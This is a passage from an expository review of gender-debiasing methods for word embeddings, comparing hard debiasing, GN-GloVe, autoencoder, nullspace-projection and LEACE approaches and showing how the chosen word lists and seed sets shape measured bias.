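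Adding names to the list would hardly change this result. A neutralised word such as "salary" has no gender component, so its dot product with a name does not depend on the name's gender component. "Mary" has a gender component of 0.30 in the original embedding, and leaving that component in place would lower the cosine between "Mary" and "salary" by only about 5%.

The p-values don't measure how strong the associations are, and the result can depend on which words are chosen. Ethayarajh and colleagues made "door" test as more male than "curtain" by using "masculine" and "feminine" as the gender words, and as more female by using "woman" and "man". Changing the result this way is easiest with one-word sets like theirs. Gonen and Goldberg took sets of eight words from an earlier study, so they had less room to choose words that suited their argument.

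### How far the results depend on the word list

In the clustering test, "neutral" only means that a word wasn't on the lists that Gonen and Goldberg removed. They give 20 of the 1,000 words as examples:

| Position among the 500 | Female-leaning | Male-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Most biased | petite, mums, bra, breastfeeding, sassy | rookie, burly, hero, training camp, journeyman |
| Least biased | watchdogs, watercolors, sew, burqa, diets | teammates, playable, grinning, knee surgery, impersonation |

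"Mums" is plainly gendered, and Bolukbasi and colleagues listed "moms". The omission of "breastfeeding" is surprising, since they counted nursing a baby as gendered. "Bra" is neutral under their rule for clothing, but a list that includes "bikini" would presumably include "bra" too.

These words make the test harder to interpret, because "mums" should be near other words about women. If most of the 1,000 words were like this, the 92.5% would mostly show that gendered words keep their meaning.

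There are probably too few words gendered by definition to explain the clustering accuracy. Counting generously, six of the 20 examples could be gendered by definition: "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding", "burqa", "hero" and "journeyman". Suppose the same share of the full 1,000 words, or 300, were gendered by definition, and k-means placed all 300 correctly. It would then have placed 625 of the other 700 correctly, or 89%. For the accuracy on the remaining words to be 50%, 850 of the 1,000 would have to be gendered by definition.

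This calculation is inconclusive because the gendered words also affect how k-means forms its groups. "Mums" and "breastfeeding" might cause it to group neutral words that it would otherwise have separated. The direct check would be to read the 1,000 words, remove the gendered ones and run the test again. At five seconds a word, the reading would take less than an hour and a half.

The list can also make the surviving bias look smaller. The 2016 list includes "maid", "housewife" and "diva", so hard debiasing doesn't change them and the tests exclude them. A stricter list would omit these words, so they would be debiased and then tested.

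Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, repeated the clustering test on vectors trained on Wikipedia. Dawkins used the 1,500 most biased words and excluded those gendered by definition, but didn't specify which list was used to exclude them. After hard debiasing, k-means placed 79.0% of the words correctly, down from 99.8%.

That is well below Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5%, but the exclusions aren't necessarily the reason, because Dawkins applied hard debiasing to a different embedding. For GN-GloVe, which both studies tested, the scores were almost identical, at 85.3% and 85.6%. Dawkins also trained classifiers on the 5,000 most biased words. After hard debiasing, a classifier with a curved boundary was right 94.6% of the time and one with a flat boundary 92.5%. A single direction, different from the one that hard debiasing removed,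 can therefore still separate most of the words.

Kenna's replication is less informative. It used vectors trained only on Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words. Hard debiasing reduced the clustering score from 99.4% to 88.9% and the correlation with neighbour-based bias from 0.884 to 0.693. In that story "he" usually means Gregor Samsa, and "she" his mother or sister. A word's association with "he" or "she" may therefore reflect which characters appear in a scene more than any stereotype about women and men.

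*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* provides the clearest evidence that the list affects such measurements. It counts suspicious neighbours. One of a word's 100 nearest neighbours is suspicious if removing the gender direction from the original embedding would have cut the pair's similarity by more than a set percentage. The overall score is a weighted average of each word's share of suspicious neighbours. The paper calculates this score twice, once for the words that the 2016 method treats as neutral and once for a cleaner set chosen with dictionaries and a list of names.

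| Words tested, with a 3% threshold | Original GloVe | Hard-debiased GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral according to the 2016 method | 0.129 | 0.075 |
| Neutral according to dictionaries and names | 0.115 | 0.069 |

The 2016 method gives higher bias scores, probably because its neutral set still contains many gendered words. In a test with 352 gendered words, the 2016 classifier found 59% and the dictionary method found 81%. But hard debiasing lowers the score by about 40% with either set, so a cleaner list changes the measured bias much more than it changes the estimated effect of debiasing.

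Another way to avoid the problem is to test a few hand-picked words instead of the most biased ones, so that the result doesn't depend on whether "mums" is on the list of gendered words. Dawkins measured how much closer 32 adjectives associated with women, such as "gentle" and "hysterical", were to female words than to male ones. When the comparison used words such as "she" and "father", the difference fell from 0.069 to zero after hard debiasing, as the method guarantees. When it used 16 stereotypically female and 16 stereotypically male occupations, the difference fell only from 0.064 to 0.047, so about three-quarters of the association between the adjectives and the occupations survived. One of the occupations, "maid", is gendered, but one word is unlikely to explain a difference that size.

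### Indirect bias in the 2016 paper

Bolukbasi and colleagues already knew that neutral words could be linked through gender. They called this indirect bias and measured it with

β(w, v) = (w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)) / (w · v)

The fraction inside the brackets is the similarity of the two words after neutralising, so β is the proportion of the original similarity that neutralising removes. In the example of "nurse" and "receptionist", which have a similarity of 0.50, β is about 4%. β is zero if neither word has a gender component.

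The main example of indirect gender bias in "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" compares occupations by whether they are closer to "softball" or to "football". A program in the Responsibly toolkit repeated this comparison on the full Google News embedding. The percentages are values of β, which measures how much of the similarity between an occupation and the sport it is closer to comes from gender.

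| Closer to | Five most extreme occupations before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| softball | bookkeeper (20%), receptionist (67%), registered nurse (29%), waitress (32%), paralegal (37%) | infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper, patrolman, investigator |
| football | footballer (2%), businessman (17%), pundit (10%), maestro (42%), cleric (2%) | footballer, cleric, vice chancellor, lecturer, midfielder |

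The 2016 results are similar, except that "pitcher" comes first on the softball side and β for "businessman" is 31%. "Waitress" and "businessman" are poor examples of indirect bias because both are on the gender-definitional list, and indirect bias is supposed to connect neutral words.

Debiasing helped in this example. "Receptionist" dropped out of the top five, and baseball jobs replaced office jobs. Bolukbasi and colleagues called such changes promising but admitted that they had no ground truth, meaning no independent record of how much of a similarity is due to gender.

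"Bookkeeper" was still third on the softball side after debiasing, although bookkeeping has no obvious connection to softball. Yet its β with "softball" had fallen to practically zero, as it does for every pair of neutralised words, because neutralising removes their gender component. Like direct bias, β can't detect gender associations that survive debiasing, so *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* always calculates it from the original embedding, even when testing a debiased one.

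The example also involves weak similarities, where debiasing has the most effect. If two words have gender components of 0.3 and 0.2 and a similarity of 0.09, gender accounts for 0.06 of that similarity, so neutralising removes most of it and β is 64%. Close neighbours have much larger similarities, and the same gender part makes up a small share of them. Hard debiasing can therefore separate "receptionist" from "softball" while leaving "nurse" next to "receptionist".

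This also explains why the two measures of neighbours give different results. The score in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* fell by 40% because it counts only neighbours whose similarity depended noticeably on the gender direction, and neutralising pushes those neighbours away. Gonen and Goldberg's correlation fell only from 0.741 to 0.686 because it counts every neighbour that leaned male, whatever made the two words similar.

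### Which similarities count as bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues argued that some words that lean toward the same gender are close for good reasons. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they are also close because mathematicians study geometry. *It's All in the Name* (2019), which tests a method that rewrites the training text, says that removing all indirect bias isn't necessarily the goal, because some associations may come from real causal links.

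This is right, and debiasing that separated "mathematician" from "geometry" would make an embedding worse. β also works well in such cases. By this measure, gender accounts for only 2% of the similarity between "footballer" and "football", and neutralising hardly changes that similarity.

The opposite case is harder. In the GloVe vectors examined in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, the second-nearest neighbour of "schoolteacher" is "homemaker", the fourth is "housewife" and the eighth is "waitress". Teaching has little in common with waiting on tables, so these words are probably close because writers use them in similar passages about women's lives. But β attributes to gender only the part of the similarity that lies along the gender direction, so the rest would count as legitimate, like the link between "mathematician" and "geometry".

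Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, raise the related objection that the surviving groups in Gonen and Goldberg's tests might reflect something other than gender, such as different types of occupation that happen to match gender stereotypes. They conclude that the tests are not evidence against cosine-based measures.

The published examples lend this some support. "Rookie", "training camp", "journeyman", "teammates" and "knee surgery" are all common in sports news, so k-means may partly have separated sport from other subjects. As a control, someone could choose a direction unrelated to gender, take the 500 most extreme words at each end, remove that direction and check whether k-means still separates the two groups. If it did so with about 90% accuracy, the 92.5% would reflect how embeddings work in general rather than anything specific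 to gender. Gonen and Goldberg's paper doesn't include such a control.

Even if the words are grouped by subject rather than gender, the groups could still cause harm. If a company's past hiring favoured men, a program trained on its decisions could learn to prefer CVs that mention football over ones that mention softball. This would harm the women it rejected whether the program had learned about gender or sport.

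Gonen and Goldberg use the term "party tricks" for stereotyped analogies and links to "he" and "she". They argue that discrimination is more likely to come from links between words with an implied gender. They also criticise the 2016 paper for not measuring indirect bias systematically before and after debiasing.

The tests show that gender associations survive debiasing, but not that programs using the embeddings rely on them. The classifier recovered gender because the researchers trained it to, and they used only the most biased words. A CV screener learns from hiring decisions and reads whole documents, where many words have no strong gender association.

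Other studies provide some support. In a test on online biographies, Prost and colleagues found a gap in accuracy between women and men. Deleting the gendered words removed less than a quarter of the gap, so most of it didn't depend on words like "she". Dawkins tested a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, using sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". With the original vectors, the program was 17.4 points more accurate when the answer fitted a stereotype. Hard debiasing reduced this gap only to 14.3 points, but it cut the gap for sentences with "he" or "she" from 29.0 to 7.4.

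However, a low score on Gonen and Goldberg's tests didn't make Dawkins's program fairer. A later debiasing method reduced clustering accuracy to 57%, close to chance, yet the gap on sentences without gendered words was 22.4 points, larger than with the original vectors. The program also used a second, undebiased set of vectors, which may have contributed to the gap. Dawkins concludes that the practical reason for reducing this kind of neighbour bias is still unknown. There is good evidence that programs can discriminate without gendered words, but much less evidence that these tests can predict when they will.

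## Later methods and the word choices they still need

Since 2016, researchers have tried longer word lists, programs that identify which words to leave unchanged, and methods that remove gender from every word and so need no exceptions. All of these still depend on human judgement, because someone has to supply the words, names or labels that define gender for the program, and these affect what it erases.

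### Confining gender to one number

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, object that any mistake by the classifier in hard debiasing carries over into the vectors. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, trains a new embedding from scratch and reserves the last number of each vector for gender. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

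J_G is the ordinary GloVe objective, which fits the vectors to counts of how often words occur together. J_D pushes apart the last numbers in the vectors of male and female words. J_E sums (v · w_a)² over the gender-neutral words, where w_a is a word's vector without its last number and v is the average difference between the male and female words in a set of pairs. Keeping J_E small holds these shortened vectors nearly at right angles to v, much as neutralising does.

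Both terms that GN-GloVe adds to GloVe's training objective need word lists. Zhao and colleagues used WordNet definitions to sort words into male, female and neutral, and their published lists have 223 words for each gender. GN-GloVe avoids a separate classifier, but it needs an existing list of neutral words to calculate J_E, even though Zhao and colleagues say it identifies neutral words while it learns the vectors.

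The formula does not restrict the last number of a neutral word. In Zhao and colleagues' plot, "doctor" and "housekeeper" lean in opposite directions on that number. A user can keep the number, along with its stereotypes, or drop it, which also removes gender from "waiter" and "waitress".

Zhao and colleagues also created SemBias, a test that later papers reuse. Each of its 440 questions contains a pair gendered by definition (such as "waiter" and "waitress"), a stereotyped pair (such as "doctor" and "nurse"), and two unrelated pairs (such as "dog" and "cat"). The program should choose the definitional pair as the best match for "he" and "she". Only 40 questions use definitional pairs that were absent from GN-GloVe's training lists. Readers can calculate the scores for the other 400 from the published figures.

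| Embedding | All 440 questions | 400 with training pairs | 40 with new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 84.1% | 90% | 25% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 100% | 75% |

GN-GloVe's high overall score therefore comes mainly from pairs it was trained to separate. It also did best on the new pairs, but two pairs are too few to show much about the rest of the vocabulary.

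GN-GloVe did poorly on Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour tests. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran the clustering test on their own selection of 1,000 words. Clustering accuracy was 99.7% without the last number in each vector and 100% with it. Like neutralising, J_E controls only one direction, so words can stay close to their old neighbours in all the others.

### Four sets of words

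Kaneko and Bollegala pass the vectors of a finished embedding through an autoencoder, which consists of two small neural networks. The encoder turns each vector into a debiased one, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the original from it. Four sets of words guide the training.

| Set | Words | Who chose them | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 223 | Zhao and colleagues | A "femininity" network outputs 1 for these words and 0 for all others |
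| Masculine | 223 | Zhao and colleagues | A "masculinity" network outputs 1 for these words and 0 for all others |
| Neutral | 1,031 | Two annotators, from the 3,000 most frequent English words | The vector is at right angles to the gender direction |
| Stereotyped | 166 | Bolukbasi and colleagues (occupations) | The vector is at right angles to the gender direction |

The total loss is

L = λ_f L_f + λ_m L_m + λ_g L_g + λ_r L_r

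L_f and L_m are the squared errors of the femininity and masculinity networks. L_g sums the squared dot products of the gender direction with each neutral or stereotyped word. L_r is the decoder's squared error, which penalises the loss of other information.

Although Kaneko and Bollegala present four kinds of words, their formulas treat neutral and stereotyped words identically. Moving "nurse" from one of these sets to the other would not change any term in the formulas. The distinction that matters is still the 2016 one between words that should keep their gender and words that shouldn't.

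The treatment of unlisted words does change. Hard debiasing neutralises them all. Here the encoder learns from lists covering 1,643 of the 322,636 words and applies what it learned to the rest. Nobody decides what should happen to an unlisted word, and readers can't tell from the lists what will happen to it.

The method also changes the vectors very little. Kaneko and Bollegala set λ_r to 1 and the other three weights to 0.0001, because larger values for those three made the reconstruction worse. Their debiased GloVe vectors scored 84.3% on SemBias, compared with 82.7% for an autoencoder trained without any gender terms, a difference of about seven questions. Kaneko and Bollegala ran no neighbour test, but when Wang and colleagues clustered the vectors, k-means still separated the 1,000 most biased words perfectly.

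It is unclear whether the method beats hard debiasing on SemBias. Kaneko and Bollegala report stereotyped answers to 8.0% of questions with their vectors. For hard debiasing, they report 9.5% stereotyped answers and 6.4% unrelated ones, while Zhao and colleagues report 6.4% stereotyped and 9.5% unrelated. If Zhao and colleagues are right, hard debiasing gave fewer stereotyped answers than Kaneko and Bollegala's method.

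*Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2020) reuses the same gendered words but treats all other words as neutral. Its autoencoder represents each word with 295 numbers for meaning and 5 for gender. For a neutral word, it generates a counterpart with the opposite gender and places the debiased vector halfway between the two.

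One version answered all 440 SemBias questions correctly. When 18 people rated analogies made with its vectors, the score for being free of gender bias rose from 0.447 to 0.644, but the score for making sense fell from 0.875 to 0.683. Another version had the lowest clustering accuracy of the methods Shin and colleagues compared.

### Inferring the exceptions from examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted a program to find the gender-definitional words by itself. The strength of a word's gender association isn't enough for this. In their Wikipedia vectors, the average strength is 0.52 for definitional words and 0.45 for stereotyped ones, and a stereotyped word can score higher than a definitional one, as "nurse" (1.05) does compared with "king" (0.20).

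Their solution is to compare two directions. The program calculates b* from definitional pairs such as "man" and "woman", and b′ from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife". It then debiases a word w only if

|w · b*| < |w · b′|

A word that lies further along the definitional direction than along the stereotyped one keeps its gender.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call the rule unsupervised because nobody has to label the vocabulary. But b′ depends on human judgments about which pairs are stereotyped, made here by the crowd workers of the 2016 paper. Other judges might have judged some of those pairs acceptable and so produced a different b′, which could change how the rule treats thousands of words.

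This automatic choice did much better than the 2016 list on known analogies. That result may make it look better than it is, because the examples that define b′ came from the same paper as the test analogies, and Ethayarajh and colleagues don't mention keeping the two separate. They didn't run a neighbour test.

They also proved when projection works. Embeddings such as GloVe compress a large table M of statistics about which words occur together. A word w is unbiased with respect to the pair x and y if M has the same value for w with x as for w with y. Removing the differences between paired words from w guarantees this under four conditions:

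- The word vectors and context vectors (a second set that training produces) reproduce M exactly.
- Each context vector is the word's own vector multiplied by a constant λ.
- The program removes every direction that the pair differences span, not just the main one.
- The vectors keep their original lengths before debiasing.

The proof is short. Writing x_c and y_c for the context vectors of x and y,

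M(w, x) − M(w, y) = w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y) = 0

The last step holds because projection has put w at right angles to x − y.

Hard debiasing violates two of the theorem's conditions, since it rescales the vectors to length 1 and removes only one direction although it uses ten pairs. No real embedding reproduces M exactly, either. The theorem is therefore a good argument for projection in general, but it doesn't guarantee that the published vectors are unbiased. It also doesn't help choose the word list, because the algebra is the same whether w is "nurse" or "queen".

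### Removing gender from every word

The simplest way to avoid a list of exceptions is to remove gender from every word. Ben Schmidt, a historian, proposed this in a 2015 blog post, before hard debiasing existed. Dev and Phillips tested the idea in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) by applying hard debiasing's projection to the whole vocabulary. This makes "he" and "she" nearly synonymous. "King" and "queen" also lose the gender components that normally separate them, so the analogy king − man + woman may no longer give "queen".

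This loss has little effect on scores in general tests. Wang and colleagues found that removing gender from every GloVe vector lowered accuracy on 8,869 analogies about meaning from 80.5% to 78.6%, or about 170 fewer correct answers. Hard debiasing lowered it to 80.3%. The difference would matter more in a program that answers questions about royal families.

Even this method needs words to define g. Dev and Phillips suggest using names instead of word pairs such as "she" and "he". They subtract the average vector of ten common male names from that of ten common female names, leaving out ambiguous names such as "Hope". The resulting direction has a cosine of 0.81 with the direction from word pairs. They also used names to find directions for ethnicity and age, which suggests a risk that the "gender" direction will partly measure age if the female names belong to younger people on average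 than the male ones.

A gentler version, which keeps part of the gender component of some words, also needs word lists, though in another form. To set its strength, Dev and Phillips used 1,000 names as examples of gendered words and 1,000 frequent words as examples of neutral ones, after filtering out obviously gendered words and occupations.

Dev and Phillips report that projecting every word works better than hard debiasing. In one test, they ranked occupations by similarity to male words and again by similarity to female words. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 before debiasing, 0.92 after hard debiasing and 0.996 after projecting every word.

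However, their version of hard debiasing may have been faulty. The equalising formula they print differs from the 2016 one, and their vectors' score on a standard word-similarity test fell from 0.637 to 0.537 after hard debiasing. Zhao and colleagues saw a drop of only 0.008 on that test.

The neighbour tests can't show whether a list of exceptions is worth having. Wang and colleagues got 62.1% on the clustering test both with and without exceptions, because they tested only words that both versions of the method treat the same way.

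A test with pronouns does show a difference. Wang and colleagues trained a program to work out whom "he" or "she" refers to, then compared its scores on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that go against them. On one type of sentence, the gap was 29.0 points with the original vectors, 19.7 with hard debiasing and 10.4 with gender removed from every word. On another type, hard debiasing did slightly better than removing gender from every word, with a gap of 2.3 points against 3.6. Like Prost and colleagues' results with biographies, these suggest that protecting gendered words can reduce fairness.

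### Removing more directions

Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. To check, they doubled the number of sentences containing "boy" in a training corpus and retrained the embedding. The length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman".

Double-Hard Debias removes one extra direction from the word vectors before ordinary hard debiasing. To choose it, the method finds the main directions along which the vectors vary and tries removing each in turn. After each removal, it applies hard debiasing and clusters the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words. It keeps the removal that gives the lowest clustering accuracy. The method still uses the 2016 defining pairs and a list of words to exempt.

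Clustering accuracy fell to 55.5% with Double-Hard Debias, from 62.1% with hard debiasing alone. This is weak evidence, because the program used the same test to select the direction to remove. It is also uncertain whether that direction represents frequency, since the selection never measures frequency. The extra step made almost no difference to the association between names and career or family words, which played no part in the selection. The effect size was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias. The best evidence for the method is the pronoun test, where hard debiasing reduced the gap to 19.7 points and Double-Hard Debias reduced it to 7.7.

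Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, go much further with iterative nullspace projection. Instead of fixing the directions in advance, the program learns them from labelled words:

1. It labels the 7,500 words that lean most towards "he" as male-biased, the 7,500 that lean most towards "she" as female-biased, and 7,500 words near the middle as neutral.
2. It trains a linear classifier on about half of these words to tell the three groups apart.
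3. It removes from every vector the directions that the classifier used.
4. It trains a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeats the process, for 35 rounds in total.

Removing learned directions was much more effective than removing hand-picked ones. After ten rounds, a linear classifier could identify a word's original gender lean only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after the removal of ten directions taken from the 2016 defining pairs.

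| Test | Before | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier's accuracy | 100% | 49.3% |
| Small neural network's accuracy | not reported | 85.0% |
| Match between k-means groups and gender lean (0% means none) | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation of neighbour-based with original bias, for occupations | 0.852 | 0.734 |

The clusters disappear, but many individual neighbours stay. Ravfogel and colleagues note that "chemist" may still count as male by its neighbours because it is close to other scientific words that once leaned male, so it is fair not to expect a correlation of zero. However, the neural network's 85% shows that the vectors still contain gender information that no straight boundary can pick up.

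Iterative nullspace projection has no list of words to leave unchanged, so it also alters the vectors for names. The nearest neighbour of "robert" changes from "richard" to "pattinson", and that of "sophia" changes from "anna" to "hagia". The vector for "robert" has lost much of the information that marks it as a man's name but kept its association with a famous surname.

Repeated rounds of removal may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing a single direction, based on the average vectors of the two groups, protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds do. It also disturbs the neighbours of randomly chosen words less, but the 35 rounds do better on the word association test.

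### A guarantee against linear classifiers

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated rounds with a formula. It guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the labelled concept better than by always giving the same answer, and it changes the vectors as little as possible on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the formula as

r(x) = x − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. Σ^{+1/2} rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the direction linked to the label, and Σ^{1/2} undoes the rescaling. With two groups, such as male-biased and female-biased words, the formula removes at most one direction.

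Afterwards both groups have the same average vector. A linear classifier scores each word as u · x + b, so its average score is also the same for both groups. Under the standard ways of penalising errors, the best linear classifier is then one that ignores the vector.

According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a linear score can still rank the members of one group above those of the other more often than chance, despite this guarantee. A nonlinear classifier may also recover the label, and the formula does not require a word's neighbours to change. *Shielded Representations* (2023) targets nonlinear traces by using neural networks as the classifiers, but it too needs a label for every training example.

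LEACE needs labels only for fitting, so someone could label a few thousand words and then apply the formula to all three million entries of the Google News embedding. The labelled words then matter more, because any mistake in them affects the whole vocabulary.

### How the labels decide what disappears

A small example shows how much depends on the labels. Suppose that vectors have two numbers, one mostly for gender in a word's meaning and one mostly for stereotypes about work:

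| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| mother | (1, 0.5) |
| father | (−1, −0.5) |
| nurse | (0.4, 1) |
| surgeon | (−0.4, −1) |

One method removes the direction between the average "female" vector and the average "male" vector. The remaining distances between word vectors depend on which words someone labelled female or male.

| Words labelled as female and male | Distance mother–father | Distance nurse–surgeon |
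|---|---|---|
| None (original vectors) | 2.24 | 2.15 |
| "mother" and "father" | 0 | 1.43 |
| "nurse" and "surgeon" | 1.49 | 0 |
| All four | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Labelling only "mother" and "father" erases the difference in their meaning and leaves most of the stereotype. Labelling only "nurse" and "surgeon" removes the stereotype and keeps most of the difference between "mother" and "father", which is usually the aim of debiasing. If all four words are labelled, the averages become equal, as intended, but "mother" ends up with the same vector as "surgeon".

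Ravfogel and colleagues' labels resemble the last case because they come from a word's position between "he" and "she". Someone who wanted to erase stereotypes but keep definitions would first have to remove words gendered by definition from the training examples, which requires a list of them. Even then, the projection would remove part of the difference between "mother" and "father" unless those words were also exempted from it.

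A related method, SPLINCE, adds a second set of labels. It erases one concept while preserving the vectors' linear relationship with another, such as the occupation a program has to predict. *Dual Debiasing* similarly tries to remove bias from language models while keeping factual gender. Such methods let users specify what to keep as well as what to erase, but somebody has to supply both sets of labels.

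The labels can also describe people instead of words. In a second experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted occupations from online biographies and used each person's recorded gender as the label. With vectors from the language model BERT, the gap between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With simple word counts, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%. For a CV screener, labels like these are more relevant than deciding whether "beard" is a male word. But they depend on someone recording each person's gender correctly, and having only two labels leaves out non-binary people.

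### Letting users set the strength

All the 2016 list can do is neutralise a word completely or leave it alone. Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, add a setting θ between 0 and 1 for how much of the gender component to remove:

w′ = w − θ (w · g) g

The parameter θ controls how much of a word's gender component is removed, from none at θ = 0 to all of it at θ = 1. Users choose θ separately for words about politics, science, business, sports and entertainment, using charts that compare the remaining bias with the damage to the vectors. Sugino and Itoh tested this on Japanese vectors trained on Wikipedia. They still exempted gendered words, which they took from a translated English list after removing pairs that lose their gender in Japanese, such as the one containing "postwoman".

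They measured damage by checking whether a debiased vector still led to a word in the same category as before. Accuracy was 94.9% before debiasing and 85.5% with θ = 1 throughout. It recovered to 93.3% when θ was chosen to give bias and damage equal weight, with values from 0.7 for politics and business to 0.9 for sports and entertainment. Some recovery was inevitable because a lower θ moves the vectors less.

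Partial removal could be useful for borderline words like "diva", where both options of the 2016 method seem wrong. But Sugino and Itoh set θ by topic, which has little to do with whether a word is gendered by definition. For example, "senator" and "stateswoman" are both political words, but only "stateswoman" is gendered by definition. They also haven't built the interactive interface yet, because debiasing took too long for users to adjust it live.

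### The methods compared

The clustering percentages below come from Wang and colleagues' tests on GloVe vectors, where the original embedding scores 100% and chance is about 50%. They aren't comparable with Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5% for hard debiasing, which comes from a different embedding and different test words.

| Method | Words or labels required | Who chooses them | Neighbour-test result |
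|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | Defining pairs, equality pairs and gender-definitional words | Researchers and crowd workers, then a classifier | 62.1% clustering accuracy |
| GN-GloVe | Male, female and neutral words, plus pairs | Researchers, using WordNet | 99.7% without the gender number, 100% with it |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | Feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotyped words | Earlier researchers and two annotators | 100% |
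| Shin and colleagues | Feminine and masculine pairs; the rest count as neutral | Zhao and colleagues | Lowest clustering accuracy in their own comparison |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Definitional pairs and stereotyped pairs | Researchers and the 2016 crowd workers | None reported |
| Gender removed from every word | Defining pairs or names | Researchers | 62.1% with defining pairs |
| Double-Hard Debias | The same kinds of words as hard debiasing, plus the 1,000 most biased words | As for hard debiasing; a program picks the 1,000 | 55.5%, on the test used to tune it |
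| Iterative nullspace projection | Male-biased, female-biased and neutral words | A program, from positions between "he" and "she" | Clusters vanish; neighbour correlation falls from 0.852 to 0.734 |
| LEACE | A label for each training example | Whoever labels the data | The guarantee doesn't cover neighbours |
| Sugino and Itoh | Gendered pairs, topic categories and a strength for each topic | Researchers and the user | None reported |

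## Checking how far results depend on the chosen words

Every debiasing method depends on words that people chose, so anyone relying on a debiased embedding should first check whether other reasonable words would have given a different result.

The defining pairs and the gender-definitional list need separate checks. The pairs fix the gender direction, and the list determines which words keep their gender component. A new gender direction changes every neutralised vector, while taking "beard" off the list changes only the vector for "beard", unless someone also retrains the classifier that extends the list. Most research on word choice concerns the direction.

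### Where researchers get their words

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. A seed set in their sense is any list of words that stands for a concept, such as women, careers or unpleasantness. Many papers used more than one source:

| Source of the words | Papers, of 18 |
|---|---|
| The text under study | 7 |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 |
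| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 |
| Dictionaries and similar resources | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 2 |
| Government population data | 2 |

The 2016 paper was among the most popular sources of reused words. Antoniak and Mimno warn that reused words still need checking, since a word's frequency or meaning can differ from one collection of texts to another.

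Some word sets contain the association they are supposed to measure. One set for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", which builds in a link to women. Two sets of surnames, one for Black and one for White Americans, share 19 of their 20 names. Documentation was also often poor. Some researchers listed their words only in program code, and Antoniak and Mimno never found the full list for one paper.

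### Pairing, selection and similarity

To see how much such choices matter, Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on *New York Times* articles from spring 2016, Wikipedia articles and two genres of Goodreads book reviews. They trained 20 versions per collection, each on a different random sample of its documents.

They first shuffled the ten defining pairs from 2016, which produced pairs such as "herself" and "man". One component accounted for much more of the variation than any other with the original pairs, but none stood out with the shuffled pairs, probably because "herself" and "man" also differ in grammar. A dominant component doesn't prove that the pairs are good, however. For words about social class, shuffled pairs produced a stronger first component than sensible pairs such as "richest" and "poorest".

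Even the direction derived from the correct gender pairs reflected more than gender. In the *New York Times* embedding, the words furthest towards its male end included "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a New York Mets pitcher. Neutralising along this direction would remove some information about baseball from every neutral word.

The choice of words can change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether reviews of history books and biographies portray women more negatively than reviews of romances do. They measured how close six published sets of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. Some sets showed a clear difference between the genres, while others showed none. One set consists of stereotyped jobs such as "nurse" and "librarians", so some disagreement is unsurprising.

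Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well two sets of words define a direction. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the line between the sets' average vectors, then scored the separation between the sets' average ranks from 0 (none) to 1. In the Wikipedia embedding, a set of eight common words such as "sister" and "she" scored 0.909 against its male counterpart. A much longer pair of lists, which Zhao and colleagues published with GN-GloVe, scored only 0.375. Those lists include rare words such as "sororal" and "manservant", which may explain the low score. A word can therefore be gendered by definition and still be a poor choice for defining the gender direction.

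Similar sets were harder to separate. For pairs of randomly generated noun sets, the more similar the two sets were, the smaller the share of variation the first component tended to explain (correlation of −0.67).

Antoniak and Mimno didn't publish their code, so van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from the paper and emails with Antoniak. They confirmed that pairing and selection matter. In their version, shuffling the gender pairs left "she" and "his" side by side at the same end of the line. They only partly reproduced the result on similar sets: the negative relationship appeared in the Wikipedia and *New York Times* embeddings, but was absent or slightly reversed in the Goodreads ones.

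They also failed to match the vocabulary sizes. They got 228,318 different words from the same Wikipedia articles, while Antoniak and Mimno reported 546,828. The general warning about word choice still held despite these differences, but anyone repeating such a study needs the processing code as well as the word lists.

### Single pairs and averages

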